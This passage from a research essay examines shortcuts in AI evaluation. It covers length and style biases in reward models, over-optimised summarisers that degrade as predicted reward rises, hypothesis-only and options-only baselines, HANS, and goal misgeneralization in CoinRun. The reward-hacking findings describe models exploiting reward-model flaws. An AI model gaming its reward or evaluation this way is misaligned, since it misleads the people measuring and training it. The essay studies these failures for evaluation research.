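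Flawed references don't account for the whole gap. Lead-3 scored 0.69 points higher than the references, and leaving out the 20 cases would narrow that gap by about 0.5 points. Even this estimate favors the references, because it removes the cases where lead-3 was furthest ahead but keeps the seven where the references led by a similar margin.

### How much of lead-3's rating comes from length

Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer than the references (475 characters versus 314), and a longer summary can cover more of the article. The slopes in the table allow a rough correction for length. If each 100 characters adds 0.34 points, as among lead-3 summaries, the 161 extra characters add 1.61 × 0.34 = 0.55 points. Lead-3 would then score 5.68 at the references' length, still 0.14 ahead. If each 100 characters adds only 0.14 points, as among the references, the extra length adds 0.23 points,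 and lead-3 would be 0.46 ahead.

So length explains between a third and four fifths of the gap, depending on a choice the data can't settle. Both slopes come from comparing summaries of different articles. Articles with long opening sentences may differ from those with short ones in other ways that affect ratings, so the slopes may not predict the effect of shortening a given summary. Cutting lead-3 to 314 characters would usually mean dropping a sentence, and the loss would depend on which facts it contained. Ratings close to 7 also have little room to rise, which may flatten the slope for the best summaries.

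For the Reddit-trained model in the table's last row, the same correction gives contradictory results depending on which slope is used. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post announcing the 2020 work, reports that people rated this model's news summaries above the references once length was controlled for. With the model's own slope, lengthening its summaries from 175 to 314 characters would raise their rating from 5.25 to about 6.46, far above the references. But with the references' slope, shortening the references to 175 characters would lower their rating only to about 5.35, still above the model's. The first calculation also assumes that the model's slope, measured on summaries of around 175 characters, holds for summaries nearly twice as long.

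T5 offers a cleaner comparison than lead-3 because its summaries are almost exactly as long as the human-written reference highlights. People rated T5's summaries 0.38 points higher than the references, and this result doesn't depend on the right correction for lead-3. T5 also copied heavily. In its summaries, 69% of adjacent word pairs also appear in the same order, side by side, in the article, compared with 37% for the references.

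### Length on Reddit

Labellers in the 2020 study gave simple extraction poor ratings on TL;DR. A Reddit post often opens with background and makes its point late, so its first sentences may only introduce the people involved, whereas those of a news story can serve as its summary. The researchers also kept only posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit how much length could affect the judgments.

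The limit reduced the problem without removing it. Labellers still tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models trained on their choices converged to the longest length allowed. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to the labellers' comparisons:

log-odds of preferring A to B = *q*(A) − *q*(B) + *k* log(length of A / length of B)

Here *q* is a quality score for the system that wrote each summary, and *k* is the effect of relative length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the difference in quality. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this correction lowers the share of posts on which people preferred its summary to the original poster's from 70% to 65%. Length accounts for about 5 of the 20 points above 50%. The correction is more reliable here than for news because the token limit already kept the summaries close in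 length.

However, beating the original posters is a fairly low standard. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid experienced annotators to write new summaries of TL;DR posts. Judges preferred these to the Reddit originals 72% of the time. The study's best system, which learned from written criticism as well as from comparisons, beat the new summaries only 50.8% of the time.

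Length remained a strong heuristic on TL;DR in the same study. Scheurer and colleagues had a model write five revisions of a summary and needed an automatic way to pick the best one. When they asked a language model which revision had incorporated the criticism, people preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time. People preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. The researchers still used the language model because a rule made for one task would not carry over to others.

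### The dataset and the judges changed together

It would be easy to conclude that news was the problem and Reddit the solution. But lead-3 had beaten the references 97–3 on Reddit in 2019, by more than on news. The two papers together cover both datasets with both groups of labellers:

| | News | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers in 2019 | Lead-3 beat the references 89–11 | Lead-3 beat the references 97–3 |
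| Labellers in 2020 | Lead-3 rated 6.23, references 5.54 | Simple extraction rated poorly |

Lead-3 stayed ahead when only the dataset or only the labellers changed. Copying did badly only when both changed. The researchers needed both a task on which copying makes a poor summary and judges who would notice.

For the 2020 study, OpenAI instead hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed much of the reason to hurry. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with them and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. In Stiennon and colleagues' sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

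These figures come from choices between two summaries, where chance is 50%, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 figures for choices among four. They become roughly comparable if each is expressed as a share of the possible improvement over chance. On that scale, agreement among researchers went from 48% to 46%, while agreement between researchers and labellers rose from 17% to 54%. The comparisons may have differed in difficulty, but agreement among researchers barely changed, so most of the rise probably came from the labellers.

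Other changes complicate the four-way comparison. The extractive baselines that failed on Reddit in 2020 copied the first two sentences or just the post's title, rather than using lead-3. In 2019, the model's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long and the researchers cut lead-3 in the same way, while the references could be much shorter. Lead-3 may therefore have had a length advantage that the later limit would have removed. The researchers also filtered the posts more strictly in 2020. Neither paper reports asking the trained labellers to compare lead-3 with the references on the original Reddit posts, which would have shown how much each change mattered.

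The second experiment seems to have avoided the first one's failure. In 2019, training on human choices made the summarizer copy much more. In 2020, training on feedback did not teach the models to copy wholesale. On Reddit posts, the measure of shared word pairs was 49% for the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model and 46% for the model trained on feedback. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it rose a little, from 49% to 53%.

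### What the reward model missed

Even with better labels, the reward model still relied on some shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues tested it on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts in which one summary was meant to be clearly better. The larger reward model scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped in 97% of pairs, so it was sensitive to more than vocabulary. But it scored the human-written reference above lead-3 (the post's first three sentences) in only 56% of pairs, and above three random sentences from the post in 60%. It scored a post's title above the same title printed twice in only 58%.

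The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better than the larger one on the repeated titles, at 85%, and on lead-3, at 63%. It did much worse on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary of these posts raised the score the model gave it in about two thirds of cases. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so a good summary of them could plausibly include the question, and the model apparently rewarded it even where it made no sense.

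The 56% is somewhat ambiguous because there are no human ratings of lead-3 on Reddit from 2020, and lead-3 may sometimes have been the better summary. Another test compared the reward model with people directly. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared the versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model 66%. The reward model had therefore learned to favour length more than the people it was trained to predict did.

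Such errors matter more the harder a summarizer is trained against the reward model. OpenAI varied the penalty *β* and found that, past a certain point, summaries got worse as their predicted rewards rose. One heavily optimised summary, of a post by a man who wondered if 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model was trained on good human labels, but none of them covered text like this.

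### Length and style in current reward models

Reward models have become much more capable since 2020, but researchers still find that they reward surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five: length, the number of paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and markers for bold type. A few lines of code can count any of these, so each can also serve as a trivial heuristic.

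Some stylistic preferences are harder to measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that leading reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular families of language models. If a reward model gives higher scores to the style of the model it was built from, and researchers use it to train another model of the same family, the rewards may be inflated regardless of the answers' quality. A comparison between two training methods could then depend on which reward model the researchers paired with which summarizer.

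Researchers have built test sets to expose such preferences. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects real cases in which people choosing between chatbot answers rejected the longer or more heavily formatted one. A reward model that relies on length or formatting gets these cases wrong. The paper also uses an existing benchmark that covers features such as an assertive tone, flattery and appeals to authority.

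Removing one known shortcut from the reward can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a published reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on free-text trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. These changes did not occur when the model was trained without the penalty. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam stayed the same with the penalty.

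Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words. Reward models also tend to score confident answers highly, so training began to favor confidence instead of length. The experiment establishes that the penalty reduced accuracy, but it gives weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason, since a shorter answer also leaves less room to work something out. It used one small model and one reward model.

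Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably reveal such a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The reason lies in the reward formula that Ziegler and colleagues used. The best possible model under that formula writes each answer with a probability proportional to

*ρ*(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*)

which depends on the starting model *ρ* as well as on the reward. The same corrected reward can therefore improve one starting model and push another into a new shortcut, although every score on the fixed test set is identical. To find out which has happened, researchers have to train a model against the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among a model's answers, and then examine what comes out.

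Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that five lowered the true quality of the answers in at least one setting, though for two of the five this appeared only when they ran new tests. None of the 30 papers measured whether the trained model had become more confident.

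## Scores earned with part of the input removed

TurnTrout's program usually picked the right TruthfulQA answer with the question hidden. Hiding part of the input is also a general way to check a task for shortcuts. A model given the remaining input may find clues that someone writing rules by hand wouldn't think to look for.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the procedure. Researchers choose a part of the input that a model should need and delete it from every training and test example. They train a new model from scratch on what is left, then score it on the shortened test. With a large language model, they can skip the training and put the shortened input in a prompt. They compare the resulting score, called a partial-input baseline, with the score for always giving the most frequent label. If the baseline is clearly higher,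 the model can get some of the answers from the remaining input. The same comparison works for judges who see no debate and for methods that read a model's internals.

### Sentence pairs with the first sentence hidden

The best-known results come from sentence-pair inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so it is labeled entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so it is labeled contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true or false, so it is labeled neutral.

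A hypothesis alone should not reveal how it relates to a premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* on two large datasets: SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MultiNLI, which draws on several genres of writing and speech. They gave only the hypotheses to fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that considers only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a text contains.

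| Test set | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres used in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels, and they apparently developed shortcuts. For an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", or changed an exact number to "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people in the photo were sleeping. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

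Length was also a clue. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example for workers was the three sentences about running dogs, which include "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts. Most of the words that predict a label are rare, so no single one accounts for the 67%, but some are almost perfect predictors. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 85.2% of those containing "Video games". An artifact doesn't make any individual example wrong. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the premise about dogs, and a person checking examples one at a time would find nothing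 to correct.

To see how much full models depended on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They tested three models that received both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts.

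The drop is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers selected the hard examples because the hypothesis-only classifier got them wrong, so a model that copied that classifier would score zero on them. DIIN must therefore have been using the premise a good deal. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts. But the gap shrank as models improved. RoBERTa, a stronger language model that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 91.7% on all of SNLI and 82.7% on the same kind of hard subset. It scored 75.8% on examples where every known telltale phrase pointed to the wrong label, and 98.9% where they all pointed to the right one.

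### How the examples were written

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a small neural network that read only the hypothesis. On six of them, it scored higher than always guessing the most frequent label. The table groups the datasets by how they were made.

| How the dataset was made | Datasets with a gain | Size of the gains, in points |
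|---|---|---|
| People wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label | 2 of 2 | 35 and 20 |
| People labelled pairs that a program had put together | 2 of 5 | 7 and 5 |
| A program converted data from another task | 2 of 3 | 21 and 4 |

Asking people to write text for a given label looks like the riskiest method, plausibly because the writer knows the label before choosing the words. Poliak and colleagues were more cautious and reported no general trend by method of construction. There are only ten datasets, and they also differ in size, subject and number of labels.

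One of the converted datasets doesn't fit any simple rule. Its hypotheses are sentences like "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and the network got 86.6% of them right without the premise. The best published system, which had the premise, scored 80.6%. General knowledge probably helped, such as knowing that a judge, unlike a table, can be aware of things. Poliak and colleagues accept that using world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though they wanted a test that depends on both sentences.

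Language models now write many of the examples that crowd workers used to write, and they leave stronger artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. The researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human-written examples, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

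GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as SNLI's human labels. In a hand check of 300 examples, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's and 92.7% of SNLI's. But GPT-4's examples were repetitive, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. The models' writing patterns also resembled people's, and a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's. Some words that gave away the label came directly from the prompt, such as "couch", which became a sign of contradiction in Mistral's data.

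*ToolHACE* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting false or unsupported statements by AI assistants that use tools. In the first version, 99.0% of the answers in one error category ended with "Would you like...", so a detector could identify that category from the phrase alone. It could identify two more categories from the length of the answer. To fix the length problem, the researchers added "twins" of the faulty examples, which keep the answer word for word but change the surrounding information so that the answer becomes correct. Because the answers are identical, a detector can't use length or wording to tell a faulty example from its twin.

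### Answer options without the question

For multiple-choice tests, the method usually hides the question and shows only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models prompted this way did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent answer in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models tended to score higher.

Models that reason before they answer can also beat chance on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question visible,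 it helped in 25 or 27 of them (the paper gives both numbers). Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised its options-only score only slightly, so most of this ability doesn't seem to come from long deliberation.

A score above chance can also come from a habit of choosing a particular position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, corrects for this in a study of 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. If a model picks position *j* with frequency *q*ⱼ, and the correct answer is there with frequency *k*ⱼ, the habit alone would earn

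*q*₁*k*₁ + *q*₂*k*₂ + *q*₃*k*₃ + *q*₄*k*₄

On 8,128 of these questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% when shown only the answer options, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of the questions, so choosing positions at the same rates without reading the options would have scored 28.7%. Reading the options could therefore account for only half a percentage point. GPT-5.6 chose the four positions about equally, which would have scored 25.0% without reading the options, but it scored 51.5%.

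### A low score does not clear the data

Once researchers had a test for artifacts, many of them started to treat passing it as a certificate of quality. Feng and colleagues objected that a partial-input model can only find patterns in the part it receives. They made a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
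|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

In the table that assigns a label to each pair of code words, every row and column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. A model that sees only one of the sentences therefore can't use the codes to do better than chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% by memorising the nine pairs, without understanding either sentence.

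Real datasets contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, cutting its errors by 15%. In one example, where the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera", the model correctly switched from entailment to contradiction, presumably because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. Another pattern can be detected only with both sentences in full. Gururangan and colleagues report that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise for 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, but for only 0.2% of the other examples.

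A low score can also mean that the partial-input model was too weak. One of the datasets Poliak and colleagues used tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. One example pairs the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" with the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis repeats nearly all of the premise, so a competent reader could judge it alone, and the researchers expected the dataset to suit their method. Yet their partial-input network scored 49.95%, exactly what always guessing the most frequent label would score. The best published system given both sentences scored 49.5%.

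Ovcharov shows that cleaning a test with one model may not clean it for another. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each judges' question eight times in random order, with the question hidden, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. Haiku had averaged 38.3% on the full set. It scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, so the set was clean by that measure. GPT-5.6 scored its 51.5% on these same questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov tested later, scored 49.3%.

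The exam had been online since 2024, so the newer models might have memorized it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests that its training data included some of the exam. But it was no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options alone than the others, so memorization probably explains little of its score.

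Such filtering is common. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), for example, removes reading questions that two of three models can answer without the passage, where the benchmark has enough questions to spare. Ovcharov's result comes from one exam and one filtering model, and a panel of strong models from several companies should filter better than Haiku alone. The result is still a good reason to repeat the options-only test whenever a more capable model takes the exam.

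Removing the easy examples can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers delete every contradiction containing the word "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become evidence against contradiction. They suggest balancing artifacts across the labels instead.

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only score from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. He considers the new set just as exploitable, because someone could rule out the model's choice. That seems too harsh, since guessing among the other three options would then be right only about 28% of the time. A better rule might exist, such as looking for the option least like the others.

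The format of the options made a larger difference. In LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss law exams, each multiple-choice question lists several numbered statements, and the options are combinations of them, such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, because the statements were hidden too and the options alone contained nothing to judge.

### A high score does not convict the full model

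A hypothesis-only model has to use artifacts because it never sees the premise. A model trained on both sentences may learn to use the premise even when it could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). On ordinary SNLI examples, the hypothesis-only version scored 70% and the full version 91%.

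The researchers picked examples that a simple model had got right, mostly ones likely to contain artifacts, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one original premise, a girl is walking an ox through a green field, while the hypothesis says she is riding it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. The original and edited versions form a matched pair that differs only in the fact that should change the answer. A model that ignored the premise would give both versions the same label and get at least one wrong.

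RoBERTa averaged 73% on 300 SNLI examples with edited premises, so it was using the premise. Its accuracy ranged from 90% when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment to 42% when it turned a neutral example into one. Srikanth and Rudinger summarise the results as consistently above 70%, which overlooks the 42% group. The average is also well below the model's 91% on ordinary examples. The wording of the hypothesis may still have misled the model in some cases, although the edited premises could be harder for other reasons.

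Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that whether a model uses the premise depends on the dataset. They took examples that a model had labelled as something other than neutral, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the model changed its answer. The answer should nearly always change, because two unrelated sentences are neutral. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, changed their answer in at least 97% of cases. For MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 47% to 82% across 12 models, so all of them often kept an answer that the new premise did not support.

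In reading comprehension, the partial-input baseline is a poor predictor of whether a model given the full input will use all of it. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD 2.0, models that saw only part of the input scored highly, yet models given the full input changed about 98% of their answers when Elazar and colleagues swapped the text. They also found that GPT-3 became less sensitive to such swaps when its prompt contained more worked examples of MultiNLI. The share of answers it changed fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three sets, even as its ordinary accuracy improved.

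A model might fail the premise-swapping test even if it uses the premise. MultiNLI's workers wrote every hypothesis for the premise it came with, so a model trained on those pairs may never have seen two unrelated sentences together. In one experiment, researchers added randomly matched pairs, labelled neutral, to T5-large's training data. The model then changed its answer after 99.7% of swaps, up from 71.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3%. A lack of unrelated pairs in the original training data explains this result as well as the researchers' own account does, because the added pairs may have taught the model to use the premise or just to recognise a mismatch. A model that only compared the words in the two sentences would also pass, since random pairs have few words in common.

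Better evidence that artifacts affect full models comes from changing how much each example counts in training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, estimated the probability *P*(*y*|*h*) of the correct label *y* given only the hypothesis *h*, and gave each example a weight of about

1 / *P*(*y*|*h*)

An example gets a weight of about 1.1 if its hypothesis makes the right label 90% likely, and about 10 if its hypothesis makes that label only 10% likely. With accurate estimates, the hypothesis alone would no longer predict the label in the weighted data. In practice the researchers had to smooth the weights, because a small error in a low probability changes the weight a lot.

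Training DIIN on MultiNLI with these weights, at one setting of the smoothing, lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI's own test from 76.2% to 66.7%. On another dataset, JOCI, where MultiNLI's artifacts tend to point to the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. The model trained without the weights had therefore probably learned to use the artifacts in a way that helped on MultiNLI and hurt elsewhere. Weighting also makes training less efficient, which could explain part of the loss on MultiNLI but not the gain on JOCI.

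### Working out the missing question

Choosing the right answer without seeing the question is less suspicious if the model reasoned soundly from the options. Someone who sees only the options "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can" might guess that the question is about recycling and correctly choose the can. Balepur and colleagues argue that models often infer the question in this way, which requires some of the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

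Three models wrote out their reasoning while answering ARC questions from the options alone. Some of the reasoning in the 180 pieces examined was shallow. For example, one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". But the models also recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements and tried to reconstruct the question. When a model guessed at the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

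These results don't show that guessing the question led to the right answer. Some sets of options may make both the question and the answer easy to guess, and a model could also have memorized the whole item from its training data. Balepur and colleagues found no guess that exactly matched the original wording, but they couldn't rule out memorization. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed several checks, including one in which the models mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but the researchers still treat it as soft evidence.

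*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. Three leading models try to answer each question from the options alone and then guess what the question was. The tool reports a shortcut only if they get the answer right and another language model judges that the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On 271 questions the researchers labelled by hand, the best judge agreed with their labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for never reporting a shortcut.

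The researchers applied the tool to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It found shortcuts in 31% of questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and in 12% of those in MMLU. The tool made the largest difference on TruthfulQA. The models could answer 83% of its questions from the options alone, but the tool counted only 6% as having shortcuts, because the models had usually guessed the missing question as well.

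That 6% is probably too low. The odd-one-out trick works on most of the TruthfulQA questions that TurnTrout analysed, whether or not a model can tell what the question was. The options often make the question obvious, as when all four are claims about what "Puff the Magic Dragon" means. *BenchMarker*'s models also stated their guess at the question after choosing an answer, so they may not have used it to choose. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions they guessed correctly.

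Whether sound guessing is a problem depends on what the test is meant to show. One question in Ovcharov's exam asks what a child under 14 may do without an adult. The options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the first as real legal language without seeing the question. That is some evidence that it knows the law, which the exam partly tests, but not that it can apply the law to the question. If a test is meant to show whether a model bases its answers on the documents it receives, a high score without the documents undermines the test, however good the reasoning behind it.

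## Experiments that make the shortcut and the objective disagree

The most direct way to find out whether a model takes a shortcut is to build cases where the shortcut and the intended objective give different answers, and see which the model follows. Researchers did this when they moved the stars and moons. The method works only if someone guesses the shortcut and the model is otherwise competent, since a model that can't do the task also gives wrong answers.

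### Sentences that share all their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained to decide whether one sentence entails another were relying on shared words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that the first sentence contains every word of the second. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it contains the same words but no longer entails the second, so a model has to work out who paid whom to answer correctly.

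The researchers built a test set, HANS, around three heuristics of this kind. Each heuristic gives the right answer on half of its examples and the wrong answer on the other half. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, one of the best language models at the time, after training on MultiNLI. Each HANS example has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| The heuristic assumes that a premise entails | Example where this is wrong | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
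|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" on almost every HANS example, as its separate accuracy figures for entailment and non-entailment examples show. Its overall average of about 55% hides this, because a weak model that was mostly guessing could get the same score.

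BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, but that test could hardly have revealed the problem because so few MultiNLI examples contradict the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found that 2,158 of the 392,702 training examples support the word-sharing rule and 261 contradict it. If the test set has similar proportions, a model that got every contradicting example wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

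Results for people suggest that HANS is not simply too hard. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the heuristics gave the right or wrong answer, so they weren't relying on the heuristics. BERT could also learn the task. Adding 30,000 HANS-style examples to its training data raised its accuracy to about 100% in every category.

Those examples came from the same 30 sentence templates as the test, so BERT might only have learned the templates. The researchers therefore retrained it with some templates held back, and the results were mixed. In one case, the added examples included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, but none that did. BERT's accuracy on passives that did entail the hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added examples, that a passive premise means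 "no entailment".

### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. When tested on levels with the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

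The agent's skill is an important part of this evidence. If the agent had kept falling into pits, its low reward would have shown only that it couldn't cope with the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes how to check this in similar games by scoring each agent on both the suspected proxy goal and the real one. An agent that does badly on the real goal but well on the proxy is competent but has learned the wrong goal.

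The number of coins an agent collects is harder to interpret, because an agent that simply moves right will often reach the coin on the way. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come from surviving longer. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The paper was written to present the company Aligned AI's own method, which reached 71.70%. That is only about a fifth higher than the first agent's score, but the method's lead over the rightward policy is more than four times as large.

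The original experiment left some doubt about whether the agent ignored the coin completely, because it missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They trained their own agents on the standard levels, then made the coin invisible and found that the average reward barely changed. The same agents played with and without a visible coin, so differences in skill can't distort the comparison. The result suggests that these agents mostly hit the coin by accident. However, their network and training algorithm differed from the original agent's, so the original agent may still have responded to the coin a little.

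Researchers who looked inside CoinRun agents have reached different conclusions about whether the networks represent the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Earlier, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, had found some sensitivity to the coin but couldn't tell what kind. In a comment on that post, Jacob Hilton pointed out that the network came from one version of CoinRun and the test levels from another, which looks slightly different, so the network might have reacted to differences other than the coin's position.

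The agent's behaviour also fits a second rule, "head for the tall wall at the end of each level". To separate the two rules, the original researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which supports "go right". The network also outputs an estimate of future reward, which it uses in training but not to choose moves. That estimate was highest just before the wall, so the network's moves and its reward estimate had apparently picked up different shortcuts.

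### Varying the coin's position in training

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it in the test. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi, put the reduction at about threefold and also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. The commenter suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that going right is not enough without making it good at anything more complicated.

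Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position less, training agents with it anywhere in the last fifth of the level. These agents could then find the coin anywhere in the level. The training levels only had to include enough cases in which going right and going for the coin had different results, not every position in the test.

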